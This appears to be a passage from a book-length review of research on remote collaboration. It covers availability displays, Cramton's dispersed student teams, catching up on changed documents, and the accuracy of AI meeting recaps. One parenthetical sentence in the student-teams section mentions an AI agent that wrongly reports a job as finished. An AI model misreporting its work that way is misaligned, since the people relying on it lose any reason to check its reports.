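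Sensors raise the same problem, because data on when someone talks, types or uses the telephone can help colleagues choose a good moment to call, but an employer can also store it as a record of that person's day. If the software is wrong about one moment in six, a colleague may call at a bad time, which does little harm, but the same error rate in a performance review could keep someone from being promoted. The software also estimates whether a person would accept an interruption, which is a poor measure of how well they are working. Fogarty's administrators could pause the recording for half an hour by pressing the space bar, and could later ask the researchers to destroy the recordings, but an employer doesn't have to offer either option.

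Being watched can also make people's work worse. In two experiments in Bradner and Mark's *Social Presence with Video and Application Sharing*, people did worse on a reasoning task when someone observed them through video or screen sharing than when no one did. They were about as aware of the observer with screen sharing as with two-way video, so hiding a worker's face doesn't remove the feeling of being watched.

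None of the filter or workload experiments had a manager as the viewer. When participants asked who the viewer was, Boyle and colleagues said it was a peer, and Neustaedter and colleagues described a close colleague. Boyle and colleagues expected only a minority to agree to let more distant people, such as supervisors, watch them. If they were right, we can infer little from the office study's "safe" blur level about what employees would accept from an employer.

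### What to show, and when to interrupt

These studies favour a default display that is small and silent and shows close colleagues whether someone is there and roughly how busy they are, with no live picture or stored history. In Dabbish and Kraut's game, icons were enough for askers who cared about their partner, and more detail would not have made the others care. Keeping no history also makes the display much less useful to an employer who wants to reconstruct an employee's day.

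People should be able to request more detail, such as a blurred picture or the time someone left, and the person it concerns should know about the request and be able to refuse it. In the home system that Neustaedter and colleagues prototyped, the software warns people before it reduces their privacy and gives them a chance to stop it. A drawback of requests is that people may ask their partner instead, as the designers who used ShrEdit did. Asking whether someone is free interrupts them, so the default display has to show this without a request.

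Software should not send an alert when a colleague arrives or becomes more or less busy. Interruptions should come from people who need an answer, and they should be able to see how busy a colleague is before deciding whether to interrupt. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that a telephone could let callers know that the person seems busy, so they can decide whether the call is important enough. For less important messages, the software could deliver the text without the sound.

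In an experiment by Daniel McFarlane that used the same jumping game, players did better when they decided for themselves when to respond, but they left many interruptions unanswered. Leslie Perlow studied a software company that tried fixed quiet hours. Productivity rose and the engineers liked the quiet hours, but the company soon went back to its old habits. Dabbish and Kraut suspect that the rule failed because it was too rigid, making even an urgent question wait when the person who could answer it was free.

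## Thirteen student teams: how dispersed partners lose shared knowledge

The student teams that Cramton studied had no availability display to show when a colleague was out, so when a partner stopped writing for three days, the others had to guess why. Their guesses were often wrong and sometimes unkind. She traced this to a loss of mutual knowledge, meaning that the partners were working from different facts and didn't know it.

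### Six people on three campuses

The teams belonged to a joint project at nine universities on three continents. Cramton analysed the 13 of its 45 teams that included her own students from George Mason University. Each had six members: two from George Mason, two from Texas Christian University, and two from a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. All were graduate students, aged 23 to 48. Each team had seven weeks to think up a business that used the internet, write a business plan, and prepare either a presentation for investors or an online storefront. Members could use e-mail, online chat, a web-based voting tool, fax and telephone, but they paid for their own calls. They had no video link and never met as a team.

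Cramton collected 1,649 e-mails, printouts of most of the chats, and 26 papers in which her own students analysed important events in their teams. The e-mails showed who had sent what to whom, so she could work out what each person knew when a quarrel began. Few studies of conflict have this kind of record. The students could not have supplied it from memory, because many of them never found out what their partners had received.

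Hostile coalitions formed in seven of the 13 teams. In five of these, members at two sites turned against those at the third, and some refused to send them the team's work or put their names on it. In the other two teams, the alliances shifted.

### Five ways to lose track of a partner

Cramton sorted the incidents into five types and rated how serious each type was in each team. She published the results as percentages, which convert to these numbers of teams:

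| Failure | Serious | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners don't pass on or remember facts about each other's circumstances | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Information reaches only some members | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Writer and reader differ on what is important | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Some members get information faster than others | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Members don't know what a partner's silence means | 6 | 7 | 0 |

Team 26 argued about whether to hold online chats. The George Mason pair refused because they thought a phone call would be much more efficient and chats were hard to schedule. They never learned that the Texas students' course grades depended partly on using chat tools, and they believed until the end that their partners just liked chatting.

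Holidays caused similar trouble. In four teams, people disappeared during what turned out to be their spring break. After several days without a word from George Mason University, and with a deadline approaching, the Texas members of Team 18 wrote to their Canadian partners, "Is it true that Anna and George have spring break now???" Anna believed she had warned everyone, but Cramton couldn't find the message. A member of Team 6 did announce her trip, but her partners still sent her requests for immediate action while she was away.

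In Team 30, a student called Paul had a mailing list that mistakenly left out his teammate Don and included someone from another team, who never told him. Don didn't receive six detailed e-mails that Paul sent. Paul spent several hours looking into chat sites and proposed one to the team. Within hours Don proposed a different one, and seemed to be ignoring him. Paul then wrote to check Don's address and got no answer. To Don, Paul seemed to have contributed nothing for weeks and then sent a short note asking for his address. Paul found the error and offered to send Don the old messages, but in his paper he still described the episode as a power struggle, in which Don showed "resentment toward me for taking the initiative and making decisions".

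Even when everyone received a message, they could disagree about which part of it mattered. After the spring break affair, Anna wanted to make peace. She later recalled writing that there were misunderstandings to clear up, but in the message itself she mentioned "a communications lapse" and asked for a chat to "discuss certain aspects from the home page". The chat never took place. In conversation, her partners would probably have understood from her tone or expression that this wasn't about the home page.

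Differences in speed were harder to notice. Some students could read e-mail at any hour, while others had to get to a computer lab. In Team 5's chats, the two members in Australia always seemed to be "25 minutes behind the discussion", according to an American partner who suspected slow transmission between the continents. Cramton finds this explanation credible but could not verify it. Twenty-five minutes is a long delay even for an overloaded telephone line, and the members in Australia were exchange students from Asia who may also have been writing in a second language. Whatever the cause, the Americans saw people interrupting with topics the others had finished discussing, and the pair in Australia would have seen their own comments ignored.

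Every team had trouble interpreting silence. At one time or another, it meant that a partner agreed, strongly disagreed, didn't care, was away, was busy, had a broken connection, hadn't noticed the question, hadn't realised that anyone wanted an answer, or didn't know how to raise a delicate subject. One member of Team 21 took missed chats as a sign that his partners didn't want to work. In fact, the Americans thought Portugal was six hours ahead when it was five, so the Portuguese members had been arriving at the hour they were given and finding nobody there. This went on for two weeks and four chats. (Silence at least leaves people in doubt, whereas a partner or an AI agent that wrongly reports a job as finished gives them no reason to ask.)

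### From a wrong address to a feud

Cramton links these failures in a causal chain, which is easiest to follow in Team 11. The Portuguese pair were the first to write to the group, but two of the four addresses were wrong. One George Mason member took five days to find the message, and there is no sign that she forwarded it. By then, the Americans at both sites were complaining that Portugal was silent, while the Portuguese were probably wondering why nobody had answered their greeting.

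Later, a Portuguese member named Lisa suggested a business idea. The Americans discussed it by e-mail without copying her in and found it creative but too complex for the time they had. She saw only the vote, which her idea lost. When the others started volunteering to write parts of the plan, the Portuguese didn't. The Americans first took this for consent, then began to wonder. When someone finally asked, the Portuguese replied, "Yes we are still (here), but you had decided everything." One American dismissed a later explanation from them as a "cheap excuse". In the end, members at two sites planned to finish the project as a group of four and discussed whether to leave their partners' names off it.

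The chain starts with facts that nobody mentions. In experiments by Garold Stasser and colleagues, groups tended to discuss what all their members already knew and to neglect what only one person knew. The more people know a fact, the more likely one of them is to mention it and the others are to pay attention to it. Facts about a site are less likely to be mentioned or to get attention because only the people there know them. Those people may also find a fact, such as when their university closes, so ordinary that they don't think to report it.

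Each side then reads the other's messages as if both were in the same situation. Cramton draws on psychological research to explain why people so often blame a partner's character when the partner fails to do something. They tend to do this when they know little about the partner's circumstances, and when they have a lot to keep in mind, such as the schedules, time zones and unanswered messages of three sites. They give the person beside them the benefit of the doubt because they know more about that person's difficulties.

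Partners faced the same choice in the map experiments, a method that Blakar (1973) presented in *An experimental method for inquiring into communication*. They didn't know that their maps differed, and some blamed themselves ("My explanation was not adequate") while others blamed their partner ("You give damned bad explanations!"). Blakar and his colleagues concluded that questioning the maps tended to work better, because it led people to change how they communicated. This was unusually clear in the experiments because the maps really were the problem, whereas in a student team, a partner who doesn't write may have the wrong address or may be lazy.

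Blame then spreads from one person to everyone at the same site. George Mason students described whole groups of remote partners as "lackadaisical" or "aggressive", or said they had an "inferiority complex". People then write less to those partners or leave them out on purpose, which leaves both sides with less shared information and more silences to explain. Slow replies make this worse. Cramton compares the situation to a shower with a delay in the pipes, where people keep turning up the hot water because nothing seems to happen and then scald themselves.

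A team can avoid conflict over lost information if its members blame the circumstances rather than each other. In Team 26, four members voted for a project idea that the George Mason pair had never received, and the pair's own proposal bounced. Both were irritated, but one wrote that some confusion was to be expected in a team relying on e-mail. The team stayed polite, exchanged only 65 messages and earned one of the highest grades.

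### Did the failures do the damage?

Cramton and the instructor at Texas Christian each graded the teams' work. Teams with more serious failures did not get lower grades, as they should have if the failures hurt the work. A count of the serious failures in her team-by-team table gives an average of 2.3 for the six teams with average grades of 90 or more, and 2.0 for the other seven. Team 11 had all five and got 96 from one instructor and 86 from the other, while Team 39 had only one and got 83 from both. Cramton also reports no obvious relationship between particular failures and grades.

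The failures may still have done harm. Most of the grades fell between the low 80s and the mid-90s, a range too narrow to separate the teams very well. A few determined students can also rescue a project by doing their absent partners' share, so a team can work badly together and still produce a good plan. Cramton thought the failures did more harm to relationships than to the work.

But a simple count doesn't support that either. The seven teams with hostile coalitions averaged 2.1 serious failures, and the six without averaged 2.2. Only unequal speed stands out. It was a serious problem in three of the four teams with the most coalition activity and in no others. If those three cases had been scattered at random among the 13 teams, all three would have landed in that group of four only about once in 70 times. This is the most striking of several possible comparisons, though, so chance remains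 a reasonable explanation. Cramton also rated both the failures and the coalitions, and reading about a bitter quarrel may have made its causes seem more serious.

She would answer that teams differed in how they explained their failures, and that these explanations mattered more than the number of failures. Team 26 fits this well. But harsh explanations could also result from conflict, since people who already dislike their partners are quicker to think the worst of them. The e-mails can show which came first in a particular quarrel, but 13 teams are too few to show which usually causes the other.

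Exchanging more messages did not protect teams from splitting into coalitions. Teams with coalitions exchanged an average of 139 e-mails, compared with 112 for the others. Team 6 sent the most, 217, partly because its members noticed early on that information might not reach everyone and worked hard to prevent this. It was the only team without that problem, and its members got on better than those of any other team. Its grade was a modest 86, and some members suggested in their papers that wanting harmony had kept them from criticising business ideas.

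The study has no comparison group of teams working in one place, as Cramton acknowledges, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from distance. Students on one campus also forget to copy people in and resent partners who don't reply. These teams were unusually likely to divide. Each consisted of three pairs, and members of a pair knew each other, but the team as a whole had little in common. They had seven weeks, no budget for meetings and little expectation of working together again. All 26 papers came from George Mason students, so the views of the Portuguese, Canadian and Australian students come only from e-mails and chats.

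The effects of distance are also hard to separate from those of institutional differences, though either can occur without the other. Two classes in the same building could have different grading rules, and two branches of a company in distant cities could have the same holidays. Cummings (2010), in *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, lists misunderstandings, work delays, weaker task awareness and less common ground among the effects that researchers had attributed to distance. He then asks what institutional differences add, giving examples such as semesters versus quarters and different criteria for promotion. The spring breaks and the chat requirement in the student teams are further examples. Distance didn't create these differences, but it made them harder to discover.

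### What happens when people blame each other

Some links in Cramton's chain are easier to test in a laboratory. In *Attributions After a Group Failure*, Bazarova and Hancock (2012) put students in separate rooms and had them work in groups of three by online chat. Each group ranked five fictitious employees for a bonus. Whatever the group answered, the experimenter said it had ranked only two of the five correctly, and led its members to blame either themselves individually, the other members, the group as a whole, or the chat software. The groups then talked freely and did a second ranking. The results cover 58 groups.

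On the second ranking, groups whose members blamed each other had about a quarter of the other groups' odds of reaching a better decision. Their free discussion also had a much higher ratio of negative to positive remarks. Groups that blamed the chat were the most likely to change how they communicated, for instance by taking turns in a fixed order. This agrees with Blakar's finding about the maps.

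For the remarks and the changes in procedure, Bazarova and Hancock used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Neither result would reach the usual significance threshold with a two-tailed test, though the result for poorer decisions would. Changing procedures also didn't clearly help, since groups that blamed the chat did no better on the ranking than groups that blamed themselves. Members who blamed themselves or the group spent longer on their own rankings before the second discussion, about three to four minutes compared with two. A team like Paul and Don's may find it as useful to ask what they themselves got wrong as to ask what is wrong with the e-mail.

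The experiment supports the last part of the chain, from blame to worse cooperation. It can't show that distance makes people blame their partners, because every group worked by chat and the experimenter chose whom they would blame. *Misattribution and attributional redirection in distributed virtual groups* (Walther, Boos and Jonas, 2002) addresses that earlier step. It describes members of short-term virtual groups as prone to judge distant partners instead of considering their own difficulty in adapting. That is very close to what Cramton saw, though both accounts concern groups that had little time to adjust.

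### Teams that coped

Studies of working teams have compared dispersed teams with teams in one place, which Cramton did not do, and the results are mixed. *Conflict and Shared Identity in Geographically Distributed Teams* (Mortensen and Hinds, 2001) compared product development teams of both kinds. The dispersed teams did not report significantly more conflict. Dispersed teams with a stronger sense of being one team had less conflict over the work, but this pattern did not appear in the teams working in one place. Teams that relied heavily on technology to communicate had more conflict over the work.

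Hinds and Mortensen got a different result in a later study, *Understanding Conflict in Geographically Distributed Teams* (2005). They surveyed 43 teams in one multinational company and found more conflict in the dispersed ones, both over the work and between people. The link was weaker in teams that had more unplanned, informal communication. They suggest that such communication helps people notice a disagreement early and deal with it, so it might have helped Anna's team. A survey can't rule out that people who get on well chat more, but the finding gives some support to the Xerox and Bellcore researchers who tried to recreate corridor conversations by video.

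Koppman and Gupta (2014), in *Navigating the mutual knowledge problem*, studied how people work without much mutual knowledge. Using interviews and archives covering ten months, they compared two matched product development teams, one working side by side in the United States and the other split between the United States and India. The split team changed how it used its knowledge management systems and communication tools, and used differences in working hours and tasks to help solve problems. The workers developed these practices themselves, and Koppman and Gupta argue that such practices don't require people to share values or an identity. This seems to conflict with the finding about team identity, but they could both be true, since routines can partly substitute for goodwill. With only one team of each kind, we can't tell how common such success is.

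Seven weeks may have been too short for Cramton's students to develop routines like these. She advises teams to find out early how partners' circumstances and incentives differ, send everyone the same information, and answer promptly. If that would mean too many messages, she suggests that members at least share their holidays, competing duties, local requirements and progress. A shared list of the three universities' holidays would have prevented several of the quarrels if people had looked at it.

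### Does distance still matter?

A year before Cramton's paper, Olson and Olson (2000) argued in *Distance Matters* that better technology would not make remote work equivalent to working in the same place. They reviewed more than ten years of field and laboratory research and named four conditions for success: common ground, loosely coupled work (each partner can do a part without constant consultation), willingness to collaborate, and familiarity with the technology. On this account, Cramton's teams began at a disadvantage because they had little common ground and had to agree on a single business plan.

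Bjørn, Esbensen and colleagues (2014) revisited Olson and Olson's work in *Does Distance Still Matter?*, using four ethnographic studies of software development across countries. They agreed with Olson and Olson about common ground and willingness to collaborate, but the people they studied were by then comfortable with the technology. They disagreed with the advice to keep remote work loosely coupled, arguing that closely coupled tasks gave remote colleagues a reason to make the extra effort of working together. Loose coupling reduces how much partners need to know about each other, but people who can get on with their own part may not notice for weeks that they have misunderstood each other. The better choice probably depends on whether the parts have to fit together at the end.

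The pandemic made much larger studies possible. Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, analysed the e-mails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. Some had already worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped the researchers separate the effect of company-wide remote work from the pandemic's other effects. Remote work made the network of who worked with whom more static and more divided into separate groups. It also shifted communication from calls and meetings towards e-mail and messages, the channels where Cramton's students had so much trouble. The data show who was in contact but don't measure whether they understood each other, and they come from months in which people had to improvise.

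Working apart for part of the week looks much less harmful. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 1,612 employees at a Chinese travel company, some of whom could work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third, and performance reviews over the next two years showed no harm. But the employees all worked for one company, and those who worked from home still spent three days a week in the office, where they could easily find out that a colleague was on holiday.

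## Catching up on a document that changed while you were away

Change awareness is knowing what others changed in shared work while you were away. A holiday calendar doesn't provide this, because it only shows who is away.

Suppose the nurse from the clinic project takes a week off. She is writing a 12-page plan with the architect, the accountant and the clinic's manager, and when she comes back it contains 180 changes. The manager made 150 of them by replacing "patient" with "client" throughout and tidying the commas. The accountant updated 25 costs. The architect made the other five, one of which narrowed the main corridor from 2.4 metres to 1.8, after the accountant told him by telephone that the building was over budget. Hospital beds will not be able to turn from the narrower corridor into the treatment rooms. Every change is in the document's history, but the nurse has to find this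 one among 179 others.

### Six questions, asked in three ways

*A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) describes what someone returning to a changed document needs to know. It starts from the few rows about the past in the workspace awareness framework and develops them for people who have been away for hours, days or weeks.

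She first needs to know whether the plan has changed at all, and finding out should take almost no effort. Tam and Greenberg give the example of TeamWave Workplace, a commercial program in which groups kept documents in shared virtual rooms. To check for changes, people had to start the program, log in, go to a room and look around it. They didn't visit often, and they missed things when they did. Others then became reluctant to leave anything urgent in the rooms because they expected colleagues to find it too late. Independent evaluators considered this the program's main usability problem and found that users had resorted to e-mail to keep each other informed.

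Once the nurse knows that the plan has changed, she can ask where, who, what, how, when and why. She can ask each question about an object, a person or the whole workspace.

| Question | About the corridor width | About the architect | About the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Where was this entry, and where is it now? | Which parts did he visit, look at or change? | Which parts did people visit, look at or change? |
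| Who | Who has read or changed it? | Who did he work with? | Who has been in the plan? |
| What | What did people do to it? | What did he change? | What changed? |
| How | How did 2.4 become 1.8? | How did he go about his changes? | How does the plan differ from the one I left? |
| When | When did it change? | When, and in what order, did he make his changes? | In what order did all the changes happen? |
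| Why | Why is it narrower? | Why did he do that? | Why did the plan go this way? |

Some of these questions are broader than they seem. "Who" includes people who read the plan without changing it. Tam and Greenberg suggest that someone who has seen a change and not objected may have implicitly accepted it. That inference is risky, because silence could mean many things in Cramton's student teams. "How" can mean the steps that led to the new version, or only the difference between the old and new versions. A newspaper editor usually wants the difference, while a graphic artist may want the steps to learn a technique. The answer to "why" may be a considered reason, an impulse or an accident.

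The column the nurse starts from greatly affects how many changes she sees. She gets 180 items if she asks what changed in the plan, but only five if she asks what the architect changed.

The framework is a checklist for designers. Tam and Greenberg tried it on PastDraw, their own drawing program, which they had put aside because something seemed wrong with how it showed changes. They found that PastDraw focused on changes to individual objects, ignored changes to text, and didn't show who had looked at a drawing without editing it. So the checklist is good at exposing gaps, but they did not test whether filling them would help anyone catch up.

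### What each tool tells her

The nurse could use common tools such as a watchlist, which alerts her when a document she has chosen changes, or a digest, which collects these alerts into one daily or weekly message.

| Tool | What she learns about the corridor | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line comparison of the two versions | That 2.4 became 1.8, and in which row | Usually who changed it and when, and always why |
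| Tracked changes | The same, with the architect's name and the time | Why |
| Edit history with playback | The same, plus the order of events and any other widths he tried | Why |
| Comments | Whatever someone chose to write, possibly including the reason | Anything that nobody wrote about |
| Watchlist | That the plan has changed, soon after it happens | Which change to look at |
| Notification digest | That three people changed the plan, and perhaps which sections | Whether any of it matters to her |

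*Comparison of Tools for Digitally Tracking Changes in Text*, a 2022 survey by Washington, Ivancsics and colleagues, covers four programming tools and four tools for ordinary writing, including Microsoft Word, Google Docs and Wikipedia. All eight use colour and formatting to mark additions and deletions. The writing tools also show who made each change and when, which the programming tools often leave out of their basic comparisons. Washington and colleagues think the difference arises because readers of prose interpret an edit partly by who made it.

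Programmers' tools also tend to hide unchanged text. That saves space, but it could mislead the nurse. The narrower corridor matters because a sentence elsewhere in the plan says how the staff will move beds. Nobody changed that sentence, so the comparison would not show it.

Playback lets viewers answer the most questions but takes the longest. In PastDraw, viewers had to watch the whole sequence, including trivial edits, and could not skip to a particular period. The replay also did not show who made each change. Tam and Greenberg suggest letting people skim at high speed and slow down for the interesting parts. Even then, the nurse would have to watch many of the manager's punctuation edits.

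Comments are the only tool in the table where people can easily give a reason. *Using Web Annotations for Asynchronous Collaboration Around Documents* (2000) followed a large development team in which about 450 people made 9,000 shared annotations on some 1,250 documents in ten months. That is about two per person per month, so most edits surely went without one. Comments can also disappear when the text they refer to is deleted. Hypothesis' *Showing Orphaned Annotations*, about a tool for commenting on web pages, explains that when someone deletes a paragraph, the software can no longer place the comments on it. Hypothesis used to hide these "orphans" from readers. If the nurse had explained the turning space in a comment and the manager had deleted that paragraph as repetitive, her explanation might have disappeared when the others needed it.

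Notices spare people the repeated visits that TeamWave required. *Notification of activity around documents* (Bargeron, Brush and Gupta, 2009) is a patent for a system in which users choose a document, the kinds of activity they want to hear about and how often to receive notices. An earlier field study, *Notification for Shared Annotation of Digital Documents* (2001), improved the notices in a commercial system by putting more information in each one, offering several channels and letting users customise them. People became more aware of annotations on their specifications. The study concerned comments, though, and a notice about a comment, unlike one about an edit, shows that somebody thought something was worth pointing out.

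### The display people liked and the change they missed

*Change Awareness in Software Engineering* (Tam, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2000) compared four ways of showing changes to a diagram of a computer program. Nine students and working engineers imagined returning to a project after time away and had to work out what their colleagues had added, deleted, modified and moved. Each tried an animated replay, a storyboard of still frames, icons beside the changed items, and a written list in a separate window.

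| Display | People who thought it was the best | People who missed the move or couldn't explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1 | 2 |
| Storyboard | 1 | 5 |
| Icons | 2 | 5 |
| Written list | 5 | 7 |

People liked the written list because it was fast, and one click showed them everything that had happened to an item. But it was the worst display for noticing that something had moved. The replay was the best for this, though only one person preferred it. The storyboard suited nobody very well, because people had to click back and forth to compare frames, much as they would have done without any help.

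The study had only nine participants, and their average rating for the list was only half a point above the next display's on a five-point scale. Each display also came with a different set of changes, which may explain some of the differences. Moving a box in such a diagram doesn't alter the program, so the participants had little reason to care about moves, whereas a moved wall could be the most important change in a floor plan. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a display by asking people which one they like.

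The participants were also at a disadvantage compared with the nurse, because they had never seen the project before. She remembers that the corridor was 2.4 metres wide, so if she happens to look at the right row, the new figure will seem wrong to her even if the change isn't marked.

### How a complete list can hide a change

Tam and Greenberg describe a case from Canmore, a small town in Canada, where developers and the town's administrative office were exchanging revised plans for a housing subdivision. In one revision, the developers added a gate across the main entrance. The office approved that version and the developers built the gate. Residents objected to having a private enclave in their town, and the dispute became front-page news. The council said it would not have approved the plan had it known about the gate.

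The staff said the key people had not seen the gate, which was a small mark on a complicated drawing with many other changes. The developers denied trying to slip it in and said they had told a member of staff. If they had, this was also one of the failures Cramton describes, in which information reaches only some of the people who need it. Marking every change on the drawing would have helped, but the gate would still have been one of many marked changes.

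The usual ways of shortening a list of changes rely on features that have little to do with importance. Flexible Diff, a program from 1992, let users hide differences below a chosen size, which would hide a changed digit but show a rewritten paragraph. Some overviews show where people edited most often. Tam and Greenberg consider this a strong clue to where a returning reader should look, but it would lead the nurse to the manager's "clients". Users may also want to skip changes by co-authors they trust, so the nurse, who probably trusts the architect, might skip the architect's changes.

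Filtering by person would work well here, because the architect made only five changes, but she would have to suspect him first. Nothing about the change, such as its size, place or author, shows that it matters. It matters because of what she knows about beds, and the software doesn't have that information unless someone has entered it.

### Why the reason is missing

Washington and colleagues looked for five details of each change in their eight tools: the author, the time, the type of change, the old and new text, and the location. They did not include the reason for the change. Word processors can record those five details automatically, but somebody has to write down the reason.

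Tam and Greenberg explain why people seldom record the reason for a change. Writing the reason for a small edit takes effort and distracts the author from the work, and the author may think it too obvious to mention. Dourish and Bellotti's objection to edit logs also applies, because the architect would do the writing and the nurse would benefit. Software can't easily work out the reason either. It could group changes that are close together in place or time and guess that they serve one purpose, but people often work on several things at once. If the architect corrects a spelling between two changes to the corridor, the grouping goes wrong. Reasons also depend on expertise, priorities and habits that a group never writes down.

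In *Write Here, Write Now!* (2013), Birnholtz, Steinhardt and Pavese studied what co-authors tell each other. They paired strangers at an American university and gave each pair a dispute over who owns photographs a monkey took with someone's camera. Each partner wrote a 250-word essay for one side in Google Docs, then spent ten minutes editing or commenting on the other's essay. Of the 50 pairs in the results, 30 could use comments, chat and the revision history, and the researchers told the other 20 not to.

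Almost everyone (96%) edited their partner's essay, but only 40% of the pairs who could comment did so. Among the pairs without the comment feature, 25% typed remarks to each other in the essay itself. When the partners later wrote a joint text at the same time, every pair that had chat used it. Writing together needs more coordination, so the comment and chat figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people explain themselves more readily to a partner who is present than to one who will read the document later.

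The more edits someone made, the less their partner liked the task (a correlation of −0.34). Explaining the edits may not help. Among people who left comments, those who left more liked their partner less (−0.40), perhaps because weak essays attracted both criticism and irritation. Birnholtz and colleagues also suspect that big changes are harder to describe in a comment than small ones, such as the removal of a comma, which one editor justified. The study measured how people felt about their partner and the task, but did not test whether they understood the edits.

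Ink & Switch, a research lab, has built a prototype that groups related edits and shows a rationale beside each group. A group can include edits from all over a document, such as those made by a search-and-replace. The manager's 150 changes would shrink to two or three lines, and the architect's would be much easier to spot. The lab is still working out which groups are useful in practice.

Without such help, most people in the diagram study said that in real life they would ask whoever had made the change. Three of the nine thought it very important to know why it was made.

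### Recaps written by language models

The nurse has also missed Wednesday's telephone call and a week of messages. A language model can summarize a recording and messages in a few paragraphs. If it has both, it could connect the corridor with the budget, which Tam and Greenberg thought was beyond the computers of 2006. If nobody recorded the call, the model can only guess at the reason, and its guess may look just like a recorded reason.

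An early trial, *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), gave people two kinds of meeting recap. The short one listed highlights, which four participants found useful as reminders. But it gave decisions without the reasoning behind them, and sometimes suggested tasks that weren't important to the reader. Two participants said it didn't capture discussions properly. The longer recap made key moments easy to find for someone catching up on a whole meeting, but was hard to use in a hurry. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2023, but people still have to choose between a short recap and a full one.

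Newer studies show that accuracy depends heavily on what the model knows about the workplace. In *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting recaps, systems did better when they also had member lists, e-mails, slides and agendas. With OpenAI's models, these documents accounted for almost all of the improvement in recalling numbers. Both the documents and samples of each speaker's voice helped systems assign tasks to the right people. So a recap made from audio alone is more likely to get a figure like 1.8 wrong, or who promised to do what. Grades from another language model, a common way to test summaries, understated these improvements.

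Some recaps leave out names on purpose. *AutoMeet* (2025), a trial in car engineering, had the model GPT-4o summarize more than 20 meetings and leave out personal data such as names. That protects the participants' privacy, but with such a recap the nurse wouldn't know whom to ask about the corridor. *AutoMeet* also mentions that such summaries fell short of what human experts write, though GPT-4o dates from 2024.

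AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model that runs on Apple's devices. The model summarises notifications, texts and e-mails on hundreds of millions of devices, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Its summaries of 200 invented news stories kept the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and over 80% when Hispanic or Asian.

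AI Forensics also gave the model 70,000 deliberately ambiguous texts about people at work, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In 77% of cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. If a message read "the architect spoke to the accountant, and she agreed to the narrower corridor", such a summary could lead the nurse to think the wrong person had agreed. The model is small, with about three billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

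*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They include attributing a remark to the wrong speaker, putting remarks in the wrong order and changing their meaning. Such errors would give the nurse wrong answers to "who", "when" and "what". A reader who attended the meeting might catch them, but the people who most need a recap weren't there.

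### What a summary leaves out

Readers find omissions even harder to spot, because an accurate summary can still leave out what they need. The best numbers come from medicine. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches for omissions in a language model's summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians independently reviewed the program's ten most likely candidates for each of 25 summaries. In 24 of the 25, both confirmed at least one meaningful omission. A rival method that used GPT-5-mini to look for omissions achieved this for only 12 summaries, so asking a second model whether anything is missing is a weak safeguard.

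The clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered. At least one of them considered 141 of the program's 250 candidates meaningful, but they agreed on only 71 of those. These figures come from hospital records, so they don't measure how often meeting recaps omit something. But if two doctors reading about the same patient agree on only half of the important omissions, a single recap is unlikely to suit people in different professions.

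A summary can also hide how strongly people disagreed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions made readers think that polarised threads were balanced. Someone who reads in a recap that the team "discussed the corridor" can't tell whether they agreed quickly or argued furiously.

The reasons for the work may not be in the record at all. In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), ten data workers composed summaries of analyses they had done with an AI system. They had to add background themselves, such as what their stakeholders had asked and why they were doing the work. One doubted that this background would ever come from the chats alone.

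### Do readers check?

The recent evidence on whether people check summaries comes from summaries of things other than document changes. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly tried a system for reviewing research literature how far they would trust its summaries and reports without human checking. Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and the average was close to the middle. These are self-reports, and people might check less under a deadline than their answers suggest.

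*First Impressions* also cites a finding that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow. Some will already have their answer, so not clicking isn't necessarily careless. But a link to the source protects only the readers who open it. In the 2023 meeting trial, one participant did use a "show context" button to find out how a decision was made.

When the person who sends a summary hasn't checked it, the reader has to. In the survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI output that shifted work onto its recipients in this way. One hated getting documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". With a meeting recap, this also wastes time, because someone who was on Wednesday's call could correct it in a minute or two, while the nurse would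 have to go through the whole recording.

### Reading everything or trusting a summary

At five seconds each, the nurse could read all 180 changes in 15 minutes. That would be worth doing for a building plan, although she might miss a changed digit after seeing "client" for the hundredth time. Ten such documents a week would take her two and a half hours.

She could read a summary of the team's changes in ten seconds. It might list standardised terminology, updated costs and small adjustments to the table of rooms. The summary would pass a test of factual accuracy, because the change to the corridor really was small and is important only to someone who has to move beds.

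She would do better to decide what matters to her and ask whether any changes affect moving patients. A language model might include a change to the width of a corridor because beds have to fit through it, which an alert for the word "bed" would miss. The answer should quote the old and new entries so that she can check them quickly. This still won't catch changes she doesn't think to ask about, so she should read every change to the table of rooms herself, because a mistake there would end up in the finished building.

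However she catches up, the others don't know what she has found out. If the software shows the manager that she has opened the plan or its summary, he may assume she agrees if she says nothing. She still needs to call the architect, who can tell her about the budget and may not have thought about the beds.

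## GitHub: inferring intentions from records of activity

The nurse had the full history of the architect's changes, but she still had to call him to learn why he made them. Programmers often can't call the author, because much of the code they depend on comes from strangers. Suppose the clinic's programmer needs software for booking treatment rooms and finds two free programs on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. She wants to know which program's authors will still be fixing faults next year. She has never met the authors, but she can look through years of their work on GitHub.

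### What GitHub makes public

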